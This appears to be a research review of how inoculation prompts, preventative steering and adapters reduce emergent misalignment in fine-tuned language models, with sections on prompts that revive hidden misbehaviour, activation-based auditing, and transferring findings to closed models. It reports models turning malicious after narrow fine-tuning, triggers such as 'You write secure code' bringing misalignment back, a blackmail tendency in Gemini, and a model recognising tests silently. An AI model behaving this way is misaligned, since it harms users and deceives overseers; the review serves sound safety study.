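### Less left to learn

Tan and colleagues propose that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves training less reason to change the model. The loss for a token with probability $p$ is $L = -\log p$. If $z$ is the token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities, then

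$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = 1 - p$$

The strength with which training pushes up the score of the correct next word equals one minus the probability the model already gives that word. Suppose the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters, and the prompt asks only for Spanish. If the prompt raises the probability of an answer's first Spanish word from 1% to 90%, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1. The prompt doesn't make capital letters more likely, so the model still has to learn those.

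The same reasoning would explain why GPT-4o stayed aligned when users in the training data asked for insecure code and gave a reason, since their requests already accounted for the code.

In another experiment, Tan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-7B that it speaks German when its system prompt is "You are Alice." and Spanish when it is "You are Bob." They then trained it on German answers with the Alice prompt. The model did not start speaking German as Bob, but it did when they skipped the first stage. So the Alice prompt limited the spread of German only because the model already associated Alice with German.

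### Or a trait tied to a prompt?

The model might instead learn the trait and tie it to the prompt, which Riché and Warncke (2026) call conditionalization. Almost any fixed text could then work, as long as it appears in training and not in testing. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, they looked for conditionalization in seven experiments based on the two original papers.

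In most of the experiments, at least one irrelevant prompt, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise," suppressed some trait, and one significantly reduced misalignment from insecure code. Training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another also reduced this misalignment. Fixed inoculation prompts often suppressed the wanted trait along with the unwanted one. Replacing the fixed prompt with thousands of rephrasings usually restored the wanted trait, but in most cases the unwanted trait increased too.

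The rephrasing result counts against the first explanation, because a reworded request should account for the trait about as well as the original. But the rival explanation doesn't easily account for the Spanish-and-capitals experiment, where irrelevant prompts made both habits spread more. Riché and Warncke, who had only one training run per condition, conclude that conditionalization explains part of the effect, though they can't say how much. They also conclude that when inoculation works well, it mainly affects the unwanted trait.

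### Prompts that bring the trait back

If training ties the trait to a prompt, similar prompts should bring it back. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You are evil" made their inoculated insecure-code models misaligned again. Oddly, so did "You write secure code". The title of their preprint, *Inoculation Prompting*, describes inoculation as a way to "suppress" traits, but they changed the word to "reduce" in the version published at ICLR 2026.

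*Conditional misalignment* reports triggers that look even more harmless. After inoculated training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when its system prompt was "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." The same prompt had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

Prompts that mean the opposite of the inoculation prompt can also bring the trait back. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked for its name in that format, the model answered "Hitler" 31% of the time. They then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, seven of these gave that answer at most 1% of the time. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the rate to close to 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters"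 also brought the persona back in many cases, though the rates varied widely between training runs. After training with a different inoculation prompt, far fewer prompts brought the persona back, and all of them were close variants of the one used in training.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a similar result with an invented token. The model often still showed misaligned behaviour when the inoculation prompt was negated, so it seems to respond more to the token than to the token's meaning in the sentence.

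Newer results also qualify the control experiment with requested insecure code. GPT-4.1 trained on that data was aligned on the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the researchers framed the questions as class material. The rate for GPT-4o was 0.3%.

Inoculated models therefore do learn something about the trait. This rules out the simplest version of the first explanation, in which the prompt leaves nothing to learn. A weaker version is still possible, in which the prompt accounts for most of the trait and the model learns the rest with the prompt present.

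An experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers supports this combination. GPT-4.1 was trained either on its own wrong answers, written under the inoculation prompt, or on answers by Qwen3-32B. A model's own answers are already likely under the prompt, so training on them teaches it less. With the prompt restored, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Prompts with a harmless or opposite meaning no longer revived the behaviour in the version trained on its own answers. In two other models, the less likely the training answers had been for the model, the more misalignment such prompts produced.

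This may help explain why inoculation has worked well for Anthropic in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own output. According to *Conditional misalignment*, Anthropic reported 75–90% less emergent misalignment and has begun using the method in training Claude.

### Adding the vector instead of the prompt

None of these experiments measured how the prompt affects training inside the model. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) did, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B, and compared inoculation with preventative steering, the "vaccine" that Chen and colleagues had tried. Preventative steering adds a trait's persona vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\epsilon$, to the activations during training and removes it afterwards. Because both methods supply the unwanted trait from outside, one might expect them to work the same way.

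Grant and colleagues trained the model on 4,681 malicious answers. One gives advice on gaslighting and isolating people in response to a question about helping them become more open-minded. A second language model then scored how evil the trained model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

Stronger versions of either defence protect better but also keep the model from learning harmless habits. To compare them fairly, the researchers put the malicious answers in capitals and chose settings at which the model still learned about half of this habit. They picked one of three prompts at random for each example for inoculation, and used $\epsilon = 2$ at a single layer for steering.

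| Defence during training | Evil score afterwards | Push along the evil vector | Loss per token on the evil answers | Change in projection after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | +0.012 | 3.70 | +5.7 |
| Inoculation prompts | 32 | +0.002 | 3.36 | +2.2 |
| Preventative steering | 38 | −0.021 | 3.97 | −7.0 |

The push and the loss were measured before training, with the defence in place. The last column shows how far training moved the model's own activations along the evil vector, measured without the defence.

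The controls suggest that an arbitrary fixed cue doesn't keep the model from learning the trait. With a random vector of the same length, the model's evil score was 98% of what it was with no defense. The figure was 97% with unrelated sentences as prompts and 95% with neutral instructions. Prompts asking for sycophancy had less predictable effects, with evil scores from 12 to 84 depending on the prompt.

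Steering and inoculation prompts differed most in models that were already evil. Grant and colleagues took a model with an evil score of about 92 and trained it on more malicious answers. With steering, its final score was 61 points lower than with no defence, but with inoculation prompts the difference was only 0.7 points. A single fixed prompt worked a little better than three alternating ones. In a milder model that started at 34, using a single prompt gave a final score about 5 points lower on average than using no defence, while steering brought the score down to 2.

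### When training pushes back

The "push" in the table comes from the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations instead of the weights. Its negative is the direction in which the activations would have to move to lower the loss. Grant and colleagues measured the cosine between this direction and the evil vector:

$$C = \cos\left(-\frac{\partial L}{\partial h},\, v\right)$$

A positive value means that more of the trait would help the model fit the training answers, and a negative value means that less would. The values are small because most of the gradient's thousands of components have little to do with evil.

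In the earlier example, the model starts with a projection of 0.6 and can reproduce its harmful training answers best at 1.6. If a prompt already raises the projection to 1.5, training only has to add 0.1. Steering that adds 2 raises it to 2.6, which is above the best level, so training lowers the model's own projection by 1, leaving it at −0.4 once the vector is removed. In the last column of the table, the inoculated model likewise ended training slightly above its original level, and the steered model ended well below it.

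This also suggests why only steering removes an existing trait. A model already at 1.6 assigns high probability to the malicious answers, so there is almost nothing left for a prompt to explain. Steering raises this model to 3.6, and training again lowers its own projection to −0.4. The real models behaved much like this. At every strength tested on both, steering lowered the already evil model's score by nearly as much as it protected the original model, with a gap of under 3 points.

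So the account of Tan and colleagues fits prompts but not effective steering. The inoculation prompts lowered the loss on the malicious answers, as the account predicts. Steering lowered it only at strengths of up to 1. The loss was lowest at 0.75, close to the strength at which the push changed sign, since adding more of the vector after that point takes the model further than the data require. Yet protection kept improving. The evil score was 63 at a strength of 1, 33 at 2 and 3 at 9. (The 38 in the table comes from a separate set of questions.)

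### Why cancelling the push isn't enough

To find out whether the push matters, Grant and colleagues changed it directly. During one pass through the data, they altered the gradient's component along the evil vector at every layer and left the activations alone:

| Training | Normal gradient | Forced away from evil | Forced towards evil | Component removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious answers, no defence | 90 | 0.5 | 96 | 90 |
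| Normal answers, no defence | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0 |

Doing the same along a random direction had no effect. The sign of the push can therefore determine whether the model becomes evil, even when it trains on harmless answers. But forcing the push towards evil also made the answers much less coherent, so this is better evidence about which way the push acts than about how strongly it acts in ordinary training.

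Surprisingly, the last column shows that the model became just as evil with no push along the evil vector, presumably because training can produce the same behaviour by changing other directions. Reducing the push to zero, as the inoculation prompts nearly do, therefore isn't enough by itself to keep the model from becoming evil.

Removing the component during inoculated training left the evil score at about 1, so the protection must come from the rest of the gradient, which the prompts also change. The prompts' effect is spread over many directions, as expected if they make the malicious answers less surprising in general. However, the test covered only one pass, when inoculation still worked almost perfectly, and the trait appears mostly in later passes.

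For steering, removing the component raised the score from 24 to 43, a loss of about 30% of its protection. Steering therefore works partly by reversing the push, but the vector must also change the gradient in other useful ways. The steered model's final activations support this. They were lower along the evil vector than the original model's, yet the steered model scored 33 and the original scored 0.

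Measuring the push before training is still useful for choosing a vector. It correctly predicted that the evil vector would protect against sycophancy but that the sycophancy vector would do little against evil. It is less reliable for predicting how strong the protection will be. A vector for making up facts clearly reversed the push, but the model's score for that trait fell only from 99 to 86.

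### What the reviving prompts have in common

Activations may also help explain why such odd prompts can revive a trait. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five kinds of bad advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The inoculated 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt restored.

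The researchers then tried many other system prompts. For each one, they recorded the activations at the last token before the answer and computed their cosine with the average at the same point in the inoculated training examples. They compared this with a text measure, the similarity between the two prompts according to a separate embedding model. These are the rank correlations with how strongly each prompt revived the trait:

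| Trait | Model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A prompt can therefore look quite different from the inoculation prompt and still put the model in a similar state. The rival explanation needs something like this to account for triggers such as "You write secure code", which should have no effect if the trait were tied to the exact words of the inoculation prompt.

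The evidence is only correlational, as Kwon and colleagues note. Their prompts included direct requests for bad advice, which may resemble the inoculation prompt internally but bring out the trait only because the model follows instructions. A causal test would take a harmless prompt that doesn't revive the trait, move the model's activations on that prompt towards those from inoculated training, and check whether the trait returns.

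### Which parts of the explanations survive

The first explanation is right that the content of the prompt matters. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide further support with a method that needs no prompt. They train a LoRA on the unwanted trait alone, freeze it, attach it while a second LoRA learns from the mixed data, and then discard it. While attached, the first LoRA lowers the initial loss, as an inoculation prompt does.

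An adapter also works for traits that a prompt can't bring out. In one test, the training data contained French answers encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model could not produce on request. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. With an adapter, the model learned French but did not reliably learn the cipher. The basic adapter also left fewer and weaker surprising triggers than a prompt did, perhaps because training had no wording to tie the trait to. But on average, it preserved less of the wanted trait.

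The rival explanation is right about much of what the model does learn. Grant and colleagues trained their models with one system prompt and also tested them with another. Changing the prompt lowered the evil score from 33 to 5 after steering and from 32 to 1 after inoculation, but by only 7 points in the undefended model. Most of the evil that the defended models still learned was therefore tied to the training context. This may also be why irrelevant prompts sometimes worked for Riché and Warncke, since several of the unrelated defences that Grant and colleagues tested worked better with the new system prompt.

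The rival explanation also accounts better for the advantage of a fixed prompt, since a trait is easier to tie to a cue that never changes. In training on sycophantic answers, single prompts held the sycophancy score to 6 on average, compared with 41 for three alternating prompts, 80 for five and 94 for no defence. The initial push along the sycophancy vector was no different for alternating prompts, so it can't explain the gap. A single prompt can also block traits it doesn't mention. When the malicious answers were in capitals, a prompt that asked only for capitals removed 82% of the evil score. With settings copied from Tan and colleagues, it removed only 21%, so how selective inoculation appears to be depends heavily on the training method.

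If both explanations are partly right, the training data should teach the model to tie the unwanted trait to the inoculation prompt and keep the wanted one everywhere. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) did this with clean examples, which contained the wanted trait but not the unwanted one and made up 5% of the data. It repeated them until they filled a quarter of training. The clean examples had varied ordinary prompts, while every other example kept the inoculation prompt. Across six experiments, the models showed less of the unwanted trait on average and kept more of the wanted one than when the clean examples were repeated just as often but had the inoculation prompt too. They still showed the unwanted trait when a prompt asked for it.

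## How far does an explanation found in one model carry to another?

Researchers did much of the early work on these five findings in OpenAI's closed models, but most of the evidence from activations comes from Qwen, Llama and Gemma. Applying that evidence to the closed models takes an argument like this:

1. Fine-tuning on certain data changes a closed model's behaviour.
2. Fine-tuning on similar data changes an open-weight model's behaviour in a similar way.
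3. In the open-weight model, a particular change in the activations causes the new behaviour.
4. So the same change causes the behaviour in the closed model.

Experiments can establish the first three statements, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. Two models can behave identically but compute their answers differently, so the argument must also assume that models that react alike to the same training do so for the same reason. That assumption is more plausible the more the two cases have in common, especially in behaviour, training method and scale.

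For most of the findings, nobody has checked the conclusion directly:

| Finding | Closed models | Known test on their activations |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | GPT-4o | OpenAI's study |
| Lost refusals | GPT-3.5 Turbo | None |
| Self-description | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | None |
| Subliminal learning | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | None |
| Inoculation prompting | GPT-4.1 | None |

### What has to match

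A similar rate of bad answers is weak evidence that two models have the same problem. The pattern of results across control experiments, including what did not change, is better evidence. GPT-4o trained on insecure code gave malicious answers unprompted but still refused most harmful requests. If an open model becomes malicious and also starts to comply with such requests, fine-tuning probably changed something in it that it didn't change in GPT-4o. In subliminal learning, the GPT-4.1 models picked up preferences reliably, while Qwen2.5-7B did so for only four animals in the original experiments. An explanation of how Qwen came to prefer cats may leave out whatever made GPT-4.1 so much more receptive.

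The training method matters because several of the mechanisms depend on LoRA, at least with small datasets. OpenAI has not disclosed which method its service uses. Its launch announcement, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024), covers prices and customers' results but not which weights the training changes. A researcher asked on OpenAI's developer forum, in *Fine-tuning strategy, full parameter tuning or LoRA?*, and the only reply, from someone not identified as an OpenAI employee, was that OpenAI won't comment officially.

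Indirect evidence suggests that OpenAI may well use LoRA, since Microsoft uses it to fine-tune the same models. OpenAI's launch prices also fit LoRA. They listed charges per token for training and use but none for storage, whereas full fine-tuning would require OpenAI to store a complete copy of GPT-4o for every customer's model. But price is not a dependable sign, because Microsoft uses LoRA and still charges by the hour to host a fine-tuned model.

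The fine-tuning method seems to affect emergent misalignment less in GPT-4o than in Qwen. Full fine-tuning on insecure code almost eliminated the misalignment in Qwen2.5-32B but not in GPT-4o. The two studies used different graders and code samples, but the gap is too large to explain easily by grading. Predicting the effect of full fine-tuning on GPT-4o from the Qwen result alone could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion.

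Other conclusions carried over better. GPT-4o, Llama and Gemma all have features that are most active on jailbreaks asking for an evil character, and steering with them produces malicious responses. But the degree of malice varies a lot between models, as does the effect of removing the features. It therefore seems safer to infer that an untested model has such a feature than to infer how much the feature contributes to the effects of fine-tuning.

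An explanation can also hold in two models even when none of the measurements carry over from one to the other. Blank and colleagues found that a vector for cats changes the choice of digits in both Qwen and OLMo, but favours different digits in each. The general account, in which the student learns the teacher's vector, could also be true of GPT-4.1, but measurements in Qwen would not show which numbers carry which preference there.

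The effect of scale is harder to assess, because OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Most of the open models in these studies have between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Within that range, emergent misalignment from insecure code was strongest in the largest Qwen model. It also varied among OpenAI's models, but those may differ in much more than size.

Finding the same mechanism in many models strengthens the argument. Cao and colleagues saw the same drift behind lost refusals in five model families. If a closed model were simply one more draw from the same pool, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, would put the chance that it works the same way at

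$$\frac{5 + 1}{5 + 2} \approx 86\%$$

That overstates the evidence for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because the five families were all open, of moderate size and mostly trained with LoRA. Their developers also draw on much of the same web text, so agreement among the five is weaker evidence than five independent observations would be.

### Reading the training data off the activations

It may be harder to carry an explanation from a laboratory fine-tune to the training developers actually do than from one model to another. Nearly all the experiments use narrow fine-tunes, in which every example has the same subject or the same flaw. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this kind of training changes activations even on unrelated text.

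They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through a model before and after fine-tuning. At a middle layer, they computed the average difference for each of the first five token positions $j$:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{web text}}\left[h_{\text{tuned},\,j}(x) - h_{\text{orig},\,j}(x)\right]$$

The procedure, called the Activation Difference Lens, includes two main ways to interpret these vectors. One is to insert the vector at the end of a prompt in which every word is repeated, so that the model tends to name whatever the vector represents. The other is to steer the fine-tuned model with the vector while it answers everyday requests, using the highest strength that keeps the answers coherent.

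Both methods work well. For a Qwen model trained only on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for cats, the first method produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee". For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

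Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven original models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had been trained on synthetic documents to believe false facts, such as incorrect rules for baking cakes. Six had been trained on harmful advice that causes emergent misalignment, six had been trained to hide a word in a guessing game, and one was the model trained to prefer cats.

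To avoid judging the results by eye, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what each model had been trained to do. It could also send a limited number of test prompts to both the original and the fine-tuned model. Agents without the activation results got the models' ordinary answers to the same everyday requests instead. Another language model scored the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5:

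| What the agent had | Score of at least 2 | Score of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 test prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results only | 82% | 24% |
| Outputs only, with 50 test prompts | 39% | 1% |

A score of 2 usually means that the agent got the general subject right, and higher scores require details. The agent with activation results got the general subject right more than twice as often and the details right about 30 times as often, though the second ratio depends on a baseline close to zero. Access to activations also helped when Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced GPT-5. It made less difference for the guessing game, because the replies of the guessing-game models refer to the game openly.

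This is good evidence that activation access reveals things about a fine-tune that its outputs don't show, but it is weaker evidence about causes. Knowing that a model was trained on finance doesn't explain why it became malicious about other subjects. The activation results alone revealed bad data or odd behaviour for only three of the six misaligned models.

### A constant shift and how to dilute it

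Minder and colleagues think these traces are a form of overfitting. If all the training documents are about cakes, the model can lower its loss by making cake-related text more likely in every context, and nothing in the data penalises this. The same reasoning would explain why a single constant vector could replace a LoRA adapter in the experiments on risk-taking and hidden cities.

They tested the idea on models that had learned false facts, by restoring the original model's component along $\bar{\delta}$. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose, so the shift helps the model predict them. On ordinary web text, the loss fell in a Qwen and a Llama model, so the shift had been making their predictions worse there. In a Gemma model it rose slightly, but by about as much as it did for control vectors. Those controls were differences between two of the original model's activations, which are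 a fairer comparison than random vectors because random vectors may not affect the model at all.

Adding ordinary text to the training data removed most of the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 documents about the false facts and mixed in as many as 80,000 web documents. Even one web document for every ten about the false facts weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a score above 2.

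It is a little surprising that so little ordinary text is enough. Suppose the narrow documents are easiest to predict with a shift of 1 and ordinary text with a shift of 0, and that errors cost the same in both. With $m$ web documents for each narrow one, the best constant shift $b$ minimises

$$(b - 1)^2 + m\,b^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad b = \frac{1}{1 + m}$$

At $m = 0.1$ the shift would still be 0.91, which should be easy to read, particularly since both methods rescale the vector before using it. More likely, the model stops using a constant shift and learns to shift towards cakes only when the text resembles the cake documents.

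If so, mixing in ordinary text may hide what a model has learned more than it prevents the learning. Llama 3.2 1B learned the false facts less well once the trace had gone, but the drop was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. *Conditional misalignment* found hidden misbehaviour in GPT-4o after training on mixed data, which may be a similar case.

This has mixed implications for the transfer argument. The API experiments were also narrow, training on nothing but 6,000 examples of insecure code, so a narrow fine-tune of Qwen imitates them fairly well. It is much less like the training a company gives a chatbot, which uses many kinds of data and has many aims. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of this kind after broad chat training, and a fainter one after training for a professional domain. When they compared a fine-tuned chat model with its *base* model, so that the difference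 included all of the chat training, the agent identified the narrow objective about as well as before. Training on documents about a single subject had left a clearer trace than the chat training.

Methods that work on narrow fine-tunes may therefore fail on ordinary ones, and a mechanism that amounts to one constant vector may be a product of the experimental design. Minder and colleagues recommend that researchers building narrowly fine-tuned test models mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the behaviour they want to study.

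### Developers' evidence and everyone else's

A developer can study its closed model directly, so it doesn't have to argue that a finding from another model carries over. It also has models that outsiders can't get, such as the version of GPT-4o without refusal training that helped Wang and colleagues test the erosion explanation. But nobody outside OpenAI can rerun their analysis. Vetter and colleagues' comparison with random features would be a useful check on the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, for example, but only OpenAI could do it. The developer also decides which studies to run and which to publish.

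Researchers can correct mistakes about open-weight models more easily because anyone can download the models. This access let Feng and colleagues correct the claim that subliminal learning is only an artifact of LoRA, and a third group could use it to settle Blank and colleagues' dispute with Hadley and Gultepe over steering vectors. Such checks make the conclusions about Qwen and Llama more reliable, but they don't show that the same conclusions hold for GPT-4.1.

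A developer could measure how well such conclusions transfer by running the same protocol on a closed model and an open one. OpenAI would be well placed to do this, since it has also released open-weight models, gpt-oss. Outsiders could check the open-model results, and comparing them with the closed-model results would show how far they carry over.

In its work on emergent misalignment, OpenAI took a fine-tuning effect that outsiders had found in a closed model and tested its cause in that same model. Developers published a good deal of work on the internals of their models in 2026, but none of it appears to repeat this. The closest in method is Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained one copy of a Claude model to describe an activation in words and another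 to rebuild the activation from the description. They used the descriptions in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and found cases in which the model appeared to have recognised a test without saying so.

They also gave the tool to agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with the tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data, much like the agent in Minder and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic released the training code and versions of the tool for popular open models, so outsiders can check whether the method works but can't check its results on Claude.

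*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2026) studied unwanted traits that came from a developer's real fine-tuning data. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemini had three traits that other models lacked: negative emotion, confusion about dates, and a willingness to blackmail in one contrived scenario. Filtering out examples of these traits worked surprisingly poorly.

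By comparing with the training of the open model Olmo, they traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher model that wrote the answers. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts removed these traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Subliminal learning is one of the seven explanations they consider, which suggests how a strange finding about owls could matter in practice. But swapping teachers is an experiment on the data, so it identifies where the traits came from but not what they look like in Gemini's activations.

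More work of this sort may follow. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to understand models completely towards problems it can help with in the next 6 to 18 months, such as finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour and predicting how training will affect alignment. One reason is that outputs may become less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, outsiders who see only a model's text will have less evidence, and the gap between what they and developers can learn will widen.

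### The last training jobs

The original experiments are also about to become much harder to repeat. OpenAI gives these dates for its fine-tuning service and the models that researchers used most:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that have not queried a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
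| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer train new models |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

After 6 January, OpenAI's service will accept no new training jobs, so nobody will be able to use it to repeat the experiments on emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, owls in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, or inoculation prompting and outdated bird names in GPT-4.1. The same applies to the experiments on lost refusals and hidden cities in GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though that model isn't on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns.

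Until the second January date, researchers can still test new prompts on models they have already trained. Some of the most useful corrections came from better prompts. For example, *Conditional misalignment* found prompts that revived misbehaviour in models that had seemed aligned. OpenAI says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a model is shut down, but it doesn't promise this to anyone.

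Microsoft's service is a partial workaround. Microsoft plans to allow training of GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027 and to keep the resulting models running until 14 October that year. For GPT-4o, it stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers at the end of March 2026, guaranteed training only until the end of that September, and will run existing fine-tunes until 31 March 2027.

A rerun on Microsoft's service would at least use a known method, LoRA. But if its result differed from the original, nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft could tell whether the finding was fragile or the training was different. Microsoft's customers don't get activations either. Once these fine-tuning services close, explanations of the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 results will have to be tested in other models, unless OpenAI runs the tests itself or gives outsiders access to the old weights.
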